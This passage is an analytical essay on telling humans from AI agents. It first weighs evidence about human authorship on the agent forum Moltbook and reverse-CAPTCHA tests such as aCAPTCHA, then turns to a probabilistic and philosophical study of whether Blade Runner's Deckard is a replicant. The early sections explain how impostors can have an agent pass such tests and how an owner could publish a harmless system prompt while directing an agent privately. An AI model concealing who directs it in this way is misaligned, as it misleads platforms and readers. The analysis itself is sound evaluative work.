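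This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only four of the six authors could be classified, and since 15.3% of classified agents were autonomous, four authors picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The earliest post containing a keyword may also be unrelated to the one that became famous. For example, the first post Li identified for "consciousness" was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

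Tracing particular posts gives better evidence than timing. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, who found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. These cases and the post that Karpathy shared show that people produced some of the most famous material, but they don't show what share of the rest people wrote.

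### The estimate that two thirds were human

In *Humans on Moltbook*, Propensity Labs tried to measure what share of the 1,000 most popular posts were written by people. It gave each post a score, 70% of which came from a language model's judgement of the post's style, structure, emotional authenticity and specific detail. The other 30% came from statistics such as vocabulary diversity, variation in sentence length and punctuation density. By this method, people had probably written two thirds of the posts.

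Propensity Labs did not report the method's error rates, which strongly affect the estimate. If the method labels 80% of human-written posts and 20% of machine-written posts as human, a result of 67% implies that people wrote about 78% of the posts. If those rates are 95% and 60%, as they might be for a judge easily fooled by informal writing, the same result implies that people wrote only about 19%.

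The clues are also unreliable on Moltbook. Propensity Labs judged one account, which called for a coalition of agents, to be an AI partly because it wrote about whether it was real and used phrases like "Cognitive Cycles". A person pretending to be an AI would write the same way. Propensity Labs says its main limitation is the reverse problem, that people could have posted text written by an AI. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not distinguish a post that an owner told an agent to write from one that the agent wrote on its own schedule.

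### Tests that only a machine should pass

A site for agents could try to keep people out with a reverse CAPTCHA, a test that is easy for machines and hard for humans. Several developers have built these, using tasks like listing prime numbers or decoding scrambled text. As Xu and colleagues point out, a ten-line script can solve such tasks without a language model, so passing shows only that some software is involved.

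In March 2026 they proposed aCAPTCHA, which is meant to admit AI agents but exclude both people and simple scripts. The visitor has to read, reason, remember and act within a time limit:

1. The site sends a technical story of about 500 words on average and a question with a short answer. The relevant details are scattered, and the story suggests a plausible wrong conclusion.
2. The visitor must work out the answer and return it by web request within 15 seconds.
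3. Two more rounds follow in the same way. Their stories refer back to the earlier ones and may overturn what seemed true before, so the visitor has to remember them.

Xu and colleagues ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, with a median time of 7.1 seconds per round. In 18 sessions, every recorded round met the time limit, but this measures only speed. Some sessions ended early on wrong answers, so only 47 of a possible 60 rounds took place. Each session had at least one of its three rounds, so a session that ended early can account for at most two of the 13 missing rounds. At least seven sessions must therefore have failed, and a site using the test would turn away a good many real agents.

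No people took the test. Xu and colleagues used published reading and typing speeds to calculate that a person needs at least 148 seconds to read an average story and type the answer. Even if the true time were a fifth of that, an unaided person would miss the 15-second limit.

But a person posing as an agent can let a real agent take the whole test and then type the posts themselves, even if copying each story into a chatbot by hand would take too long. Anyone who joined Moltbook in the intended way already has an agent. Xu and colleagues reply that if a model completes the test from end to end, then an agent did take it, but they concede that they can't exclude a person who uses outside tools to meet the time limit. Passing the test also doesn't show what writes the posts afterwards, which is what Moltbook's readers want to know.

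Suppose that 65% of genuine agents pass the test. Suppose also that 80% of human impostors have an agent take it for them, that these agents also pass 65% of the time, and that the other impostors fail. Then 52% of impostors pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 65 ÷ 52, or 1.25, and raises the probability that an account is a genuine agent from 50% to only 56%.

Moltbook now has its own reverse CAPTCHA, which it can apply before releasing a post. Even if every post is tested, a person can write one and have a program solve the puzzle. According to Exame, a person can also set up a program that uses AI both to solve the test and to publish.

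*Behind the Prompt* suggests that a platform could partly settle who directs its agents by disclosing their system prompts. An owner could still publish a harmless prompt and give the real orders privately, so readers would also need the agent's log, kept by someone other than the owner.

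## The dispute over Deckard in Blade Runner

Viewers have argued for decades about whether Rick Deckard, who hunts replicants in Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), is a replicant himself. Because he is fictional, there are no records of him outside the film to check, whereas the logs that would show who directed a Moltbook post exist, or once did, on somebody's computer.

The film's opening text, which Shanahan (2014) quotes in *Philosophy and Blade Runner*, describes replicants as virtually identical to humans but stronger, and at least as intelligent as the engineers who created them. People use them as slave labour on other planets. After a mutiny, the authorities made it a capital offence for a replicant to be on Earth, and police officers called blade runners shoot any they find. Deckard has quit the force, but his former captain, Bryant, makes him return to kill four replicants who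 have reached Los Angeles.

Replicants have living bodies and brains, so the dispute concerns only Deckard's history. He believes he is human, but so did Rachael, a replicant with another woman's memories.

### The Voight-Kampff test

Blade runners identify replicants with the Voight-Kampff test. The examiner describes upsetting scenes while a machine records the subject's bodily reactions. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Blade Runner's Replicants "Human"?* quotes a question in which the subject has turned a tortoise on its back in the desert and isn't helping it. The test assumes that only humans feel empathy and that nobody can fake its bodily signs.

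*Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (Dick, 1968), the novel that the film adapts, describes the equipment in more detail and spells the name "Voigt-Kampff". A disc on the cheek measures the widening of small blood vessels that causes a blush, and a thin beam of light tracks tension in the eye muscles. The examiner disregards what the subject says and relies on these readings. When Deckard describes a cook dropping a live lobster into boiling water, Rachael exclaims that it is awful, but the needles don't move, so he concludes that her horror is an act.

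The neuroscientist Chris Frith told Nautilus that there is real science behind the Voight-Kampff test. Disturbing pictures enlarge the pupils and increase sweating and heart rate, and some patients with brain damage react emotionally to pictures of a spouse they can't remember. Frith compared the test to a polygraph, which can mistake anxious innocent people for liars and miss psychopaths. Because the Voight-Kampff test looks for a missing reaction, it would instead mistake psychopaths for replicants and miss any replicant who had feelings.

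In *Deckard Is Human*, bloodiedquill points out that Deckard usually needs twenty or thirty questions to identify a replicant, but more than a hundred to identify Rachael. If he starts at even odds that the subject is a replicant and stops at 1,000 to 1, then in a test of 25 questions each reaction multiplies the odds by about 1.32 on average. In a test of 100 questions, each multiplies them by only about 1.07, so Rachael's reaction to any one question is almost as likely to come from a human. If the average were 1.01, identifying a replicant would take nearly 700 questions.

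The extra questions help less than this calculation suggests, because most of them concern harm to animals, and someone who feels little for animals will react weakly to all of those.

In the novel, Inspector Bryant worries that the test could mistake some humans for androids. Psychiatrists in Leningrad want to try it on patients with "flattening of affect", meaning weak emotional reactions, because they suspect that a small class of humans would fail. "You'd be wrong, but by then they'd be dead," Bryant tells Deckard. He agrees that nearly all such people would be in institutions, and Deckard puts the odds of an exception at a million to one.

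At those odds, a large share of the suspects could still be human. Suppose that six androids are hiding among three million people, that one person in a million has flattened emotions and lives undetected, and that the police test everyone. Even a test that never misses an android will pick out nine suspects, three of them human. The penalty is death, yet each suspect would have only a 67% probability of being an android, which is below the 90% threshold discussed earlier for suspending a forum account.

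Dick defended the test in remarks reproduced on the web page *Philip K. Dick*, calling it "probably as valid a test as there is ever going to be" because it tests for concern for other living beings. On this view, replicants deserve our concern only if they show concern themselves. This defends the test as a measure of character. According to BFI's *Blade Runner* (2015), Dick used "android" as a metaphor for people who are physiologically human but behave in a non-human way, so a cold-hearted human who failed the test would still fit the metaphor. But a police officer who relied on the test to find out who was manufactured would kill that human by mistake. The philosopher Deborah Knight made the same point to Smithsonian magazine, saying that sociopaths are human too.

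The film's replicants cause the opposite error. Shanahan notes that some of them seem more empathic than the humans, while the novel's androids are incapable of empathy, so the test might well work on Dick's androids but fail on Scott's replicants.

### A trial of the test

In the novel, Bryant arranges a blind trial by asking the manufacturer to mix humans with androids and not tell Deckard which are which. Rachael, the first of ten subjects, tests as an android. Eldon Rosen, the head of the company, says she is his niece and reacts oddly because she grew up on a spaceship. Deckard believes him. The company has discredited a correct result by exploiting a known weakness in the test.

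Before leaving, Deckard asks for one more try and tells Rachael that his briefcase is made of human baby skin. The needles swing wildly, but only after a pause, whereas a human would have reacted immediately. Rosen then admits that she is an android.

Deckard goes home satisfied without testing the other nine. His one success is weak evidence that the test works, since a test that caught only one android in twenty would have a 5% chance of catching the first one tested. He has also tested nobody he knows to be human, so he has learned nothing about how often the test mistakes humans for androids, which was the Leningrad psychiatrists' concern.

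### Bone marrow and reflexes

A bone marrow analysis can also distinguish the novel's androids from humans. It is slow and painful for a living person, and the courts have ruled that nobody has to undergo it, because it would amount to self-incrimination. Police laboratories therefore mostly use this more reliable test on corpses, when it is too late to affect the decision to kill. After Deckard shoots Polokov, who was posing as a Soviet policeman, a laboratory confirms that he was an android.

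The film mentions no such test. Perhaps its replicants have ordinary marrow, since a quick laboratory test would spare blade runners the hundred questions.

A rival police department in the novel uses the Boneli test, which measures how quickly a subject presses a button after a sound or a flash. An android supposedly reacts several microseconds more slowly than a human, and ten presses are enough to tell. With those figures, the test couldn't work. If the difference were 5 microseconds and a person's reaction time varied by 20 milliseconds from one press to the next, an examiner would need more than 170 million presses to keep both error rates at 5%.

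### Deckard's result in the novel

Luba Luft, an android opera singer, asks Deckard whether he has taken his own test (LitCharts, *Miss Luba Luft Quotes in Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*). Deckard later tells a police official that he has taken it before and would take it again. But the officer who arrested him has already suggested that he may be an android with false memories, in which case his memory of passing would not be evidence that he is human.

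BR-Insight's *Deckard's Identity Debate* records that Deckard turns out to be human when he eventually has another bounty hunter, Phil Resch, test him. Resch has briefly had the same worry about himself, because an android posing as a police inspector falsely told Deckard that Resch was an android with synthetic memories. Resch takes the test too and is human, so his case is the opposite of Rachael's.

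The novel's result is only weak evidence about the film, because Scott's Deckard has the same name and job but a different life, and the film reverses the novel's view of androids. Shanahan calls the film a transmutation of the novel rather than an adaptation.

### The evidence in the film

Shanahan counts seven versions of *Blade Runner*. The most relevant here are the 1982 theatrical release, the 1992 Director's Cut and the 2007 Final Cut.

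Most of the dispute concerns a unicorn. At the end of all three versions, Deckard finds an origami unicorn that Gaff, another policeman, has left at his flat. In the two later versions, Deckard daydreams about a unicorn earlier in the film, and nothing suggests that he told anyone. Gaff seems to know about it the way Deckard knew about Rachael's spider, presumably from a file on implanted memories.

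Frith described the Guilty Knowledge Test, a more plausible relative of the polygraph, in which investigators show a suspect something only someone who was at the crime scene would recognise. Gaff's unicorn and Deckard's story about the spider work the other way round, because the investigator shows that he knows something only the subject should know.

If Deckard is a replicant, Gaff must have seen his file and decided to reveal it for the origami unicorn to match Deckard's daydream, which might have a probability of 20%. If Deckard is human, the match is a coincidence, which might have a probability of 2%. The critic Dean Buckley notes that Gaff uses origami to comment on Deckard, folding a chicken to call him a coward, and that a unicorn could stand for something people seek although it doesn't exist, such as a future with Rachael. The theatrical release has no unicorn daydream, so the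 origami shows only that Gaff came to the flat and let Rachael live.

The photographs in Deckard's flat appear in every version of the film. BR-Insight points out that none is recent or in colour, and that replicants treasure photographs because they have no real past. Collider takes them as a sign that Deckard has a long human history. Many people display old family pictures, so the photographs only slightly favour the view that he is a replicant.

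In one shot, Deckard stands out of focus behind Rachael and his eyes briefly glow, as replicants' eyes sometimes do in the film. Collider acknowledges that this may have been a lighting mistake. The characters probably can't see the glow, since blade runners could otherwise look for it instead of asking questions. The glow is better evidence of what the filmmakers wanted viewers to suspect than of what Deckard is.

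Rachael asks Deckard whether he has taken the Voight-Kampff test himself, and he doesn't answer. *The Parting of the Mist*, an essay arguing that he is a replicant, treats his silence as a hint. But he has just survived a beating, he has been drinking, and he seems to have fallen asleep. A replicant who believed he was human would have no more reason to avoid the question than a human would, so the silence is about equally likely whether Deckard is a replicant or a human.

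Deckard's weakness suggests that he is human. Leon beats him badly before Rachael saves him, and he survives his fight with Batty, the replicants' leader, only because Batty pulls him to safety. A manufacturer might give a replicant ordinary strength so that he could pass as human, and Rachael never shows unusual strength either. But ordinary strength would be an odd choice for a replicant whose job is to fight stronger ones.

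The behaviour of Deckard's colleagues is probably the best evidence that he is human. bloodiedquill observes that Bryant treats him as an experienced former blade runner and that nobody calls him a "skin-job", the police slur for replicants. If Deckard is a recent product of Tyrell's company, at least some of his colleagues must be pretending to share a past with him, and the film never explains who arranged the pretence.

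Guesses at the probabilities make it possible to combine the evidence:

| Evidence | Versions | Probability if a replicant | Probability if human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaff's origami matches the daydream | 1992 and 2007 | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Old photographs | All three | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Glint in the eyes | All three | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| No answer to Rachael | All three | 50% | 50% | 1 |
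| Physical weakness | All three | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Colleagues treat him as an old hand | All three | 20% | 100% | 0.2 |

Without the first row, the ratios multiply to 0.2, so even odds become a 17% probability that Deckard is a replicant. With it, they multiply to 2, and the probability becomes 67%. The result depends on both the version of the film and the guesses. Putting the chance of a coincidental unicorn at 5%, for example, would lower the 67% to 44%.

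The even starting odds are also an assumption. A policeman in Deckard's Los Angeles would start from the share of replicants in the city's population, which must be tiny, and a ratio of 2 would leave him almost certain that Deckard was human. A viewer has reason to start with higher odds that he is a replicant. SlashFilm's *Blade Runner's Big Unanswered Question Was Kept A Secret From Harrison Ford* remarks that stories about human-like robots inevitably reveal that a supposedly human main character is a robot.

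Apparent coincidences in a film may also be deliberate. A real detective has to ask how often two people happen to think of unicorns, but somebody chose to put both unicorns in the Director's Cut, so it is natural to ask the filmmakers what they meant.

### What the filmmakers say

In a 2007 interview with *Wired*, which Buckley quotes, Scott said that Deckard "always in my mind was a replicant". In another excerpt, in WhatCulture's *Ridley Scott talks BLADE RUNNER*, he insisted that the idea was on paper and was "the whole point of Gaff".

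Ridley Scott's memory of the film's history is less reliable than his certainty suggests. Michael Arick, who found a lost early print known as the workprint, recalled that Scott watched it and insisted he had seen the unicorn daydream, which wasn't there. The BFI says the producers removed the daydream after bad test screenings. But Shanahan reports that the first test audiences saw the workprint, so the daydream must have been missing before they complained.

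Harrison Ford, who plays Deckard, has changed his account of the character. BR-Insight quotes a 1992 interview in *Details* in which he said that Scott wanted the audience to discover that Deckard was a replicant, and that he fought this because the audience "needed somebody to cheer for". He later told a BBC programme that viewers deserved one human being on screen. In 2023 he told *Esquire*, "I always knew that I was a replicant," and said he had wanted to push back against it, as a replicant who wanted to be human would. Film Stories' *Harrison Ford U-turns on decades-long Blade Runner disagreement* treats these statements as contradictory.

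The two accounts agree that Ford knew Scott wanted Deckard to be a replicant, though the headline of SlashFilm's article indicates that the idea was at some point a secret from him. They differ over whether he accepted it. Either way, his performance can't settle whether Deckard is one, because an actor playing a replicant who sincerely believes he is human should play him exactly like a human.

Hampton Fancher, who wrote the first drafts of the screenplay, has said that he didn't write Deckard as a replicant, according to CinemaBlend's *Blade Runner's Harrison Ford Weighs In On Long-Standing Deckard Replicant Debate*. He did experiment with an ending that would make viewers wonder whether Deckard was one, bloodiedquill reports. His co-writer, David Peoples, drafted a passage in which Deckard recognises Batty as a brother, but he meant that humans, like replicants, have makers and limited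 lives. In early drafts, according to BR-Insight, Gaff tells Deckard that he has done a man's job, then asks whether he is sure he is a man. The 1982 release left out Fancher's ending, Peoples's passage and Gaff's question.

Fancher prefers not to say whether Deckard is a replicant. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is Deckard a replicant?* (2017), he said that calling Deckard a replicant "closes the door on the party". He and Michael Green wrote the sequel, *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), in which an elderly Deckard is still alive. Wallace, the manufacturer who has replaced Tyrell, suggests that Tyrell may have designed Deckard to fall in love with Rachael, but does not confirm it.

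Green told the newspaper that they had built the ambiguity into the story, and he was delighted that viewers still disagreed but came out surer of the opinion they already held. If the two camps had agreed on how to interpret the new film, it would have moved them in the same direction, but each seems to have interpreted it according to what it already believed.

### What could make an answer true

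It is less clear what Scott and Fancher disagree about than it would be if they disagreed about a real person's birthplace, because there is no real Deckard for them to be right or wrong about. Yet some statements about fictional people are plainly true and others plainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the example that Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective and not a plodding policeman. It suggests reading "Holmes was a brilliant detective" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes was a brilliant detective", which leaves open what makes the longer statement true.

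Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, answered with possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been:

1. Consider the worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact.
2. Of these, keep the ones that differ least from the real world, or from the world as the story's original community believed it to be.
3. Whatever is true in all the remaining worlds is true in the story.

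The theory explains how a story can contain facts that it never states. *Blade Runner* doesn't need to mention that the Moon orbits the Earth for this to be true in the film, because it is true in the possible worlds most like ours where the film's events happen.

The theory implies that Deckard is human in the theatrical release. A world in which he is a replicant needs a secret programme, a false career and colleagues who keep quiet, and the plot requires none of them. The Final Cut requires either that secret programme or a coincidence in which Gaff happens to fold an origami unicorn after Deckard has daydreamed about one. The coincidence seems the smaller departure from reality, so Deckard would be human there too.

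Many viewers would find that result absurd, because they know what a scene like this is for. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983) accounts for such knowledge by describing fiction as a game in which the audience pretends to learn facts from several storytellers at once. The dragon Scrulch can breathe fire even in a tale that never mentions it, because the audience has learned from other tales that dragons do. A viewer could likewise infer that Deckard is a replicant, having learned from many stories that androids have implanted memories and that a stranger who knows your private thoughts has read your file.

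So the theory doesn't settle whether Deckard is a replicant in the Final Cut until someone decides how much other stories should count. If he is a replicant in some of the closest worlds and human in others, it is true in the film that he is one or the other, but neither "he is a replicant" nor "he is human" is true there.

The film's several versions add another complication. Lewis discusses stories that contradict themselves, such as the Holmes stories, where some passages put Watson's one war wound in his shoulder and others in his leg. He divides such a story into consistent fragments and offers two methods for deciding what is true in it. On the method of intersection, only what is true in every fragment is true in the story. On the method of union, which he came to prefer, anything true in at least one fragment is true in the story, though a combination of such truths may not be.

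Suppose the cuts are fragments of one story, and Deckard is human in the first and a replicant in the last. If a claim is true in the story only when it is true in every fragment (the method of intersection), neither answer is true. If it has to be true in only one fragment (the method of union), it is true that he is human and true that he is a replicant, but not true that he is both. It is simpler to treat the cuts as separate stories, so a viewer who asks whether Deckard is a replicant has to say which cut they mean.

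A rival approach treats the author's intention as decisive. The director's purpose is the best explanation of why the daydream is in the film. But the film had several authors, and Fancher's intention differed from Scott's. An author can also fail to put an intention into the work, as Scott did in 1982, whether or not the producers were to blame. Buckley mentions that Ray Bradbury, in later life, denied that *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel about state book-burning, was about censorship. If intention alone determined meaning, Bradbury's denial would have changed what the novel was about. Scott's word is good evidence of what the daydream means, but the film still has to support that reading.

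The remaining view is that the story does not determine whether Deckard is human or a replicant. Currie (1986) writes of a character whose exact looks are up to readers to decide, and Deckard's origin might be the same kind of gap. Collider argues that the doubt is the film's achievement. bloodiedquill objects that a good ambiguity needs two coherent readings, and that only the human one is coherent. Buckley finds a problem with each reading. If Deckard is a replicant, nobody in the film seems to have made him, and if he is human, the daydream has no purpose.

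The most defensible reading is that Deckard is human in the theatrical release and of undetermined origin in the later cuts, which hint that he is a replicant but don't establish that he was manufactured. A viewer who puts great weight on Scott's intention, or on what similar scenes mean in other films, can reasonably conclude that he is a replicant in the Final Cut.

### A real person in Deckard's position

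Scott could change what was true of Deckard, or at least what was open to interpretation, by adding a few seconds of film in 1992. If a real man were in Deckard's position, no later decision could change whether he had been manufactured, even if no records or witnesses survived. If an engineer said she had always thought of him as a replicant, an examiner would ask whether she had been there when he was made.

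An examiner could also find new evidence in a real case, such as old records, a childhood neighbour's testimony, or signs in the man's teeth that he was made as an adult. New evidence about Deckard can come only from filmmakers, and Green and Fancher deliberately kept theirs inconclusive. Nobody arranges real evidence to keep an argument going, so the long deadlock over Deckard is weak evidence of how often real cases would end in deadlock.

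The dispute is still a useful exercise in weighing evidence. Viewers who saw the same scenes can reach opposite conclusions because they start from different base rates. Others can disagree because only some have seen a version that includes Deckard's daydream. Neither a maker's confidence nor the agent's own can replace a record of the agent's origin.

Within the story, there should be a record of what Deckard is. bloodiedquill points out that if he is a replicant, he must have a model designation and a date of manufacture, and that in *Blade Runner 2049* a detective finds Gaff, who knows the answer according to Scott. The detective could ask Gaff, but viewers have no answer to discover unless someone writes a scene in which he gives one.
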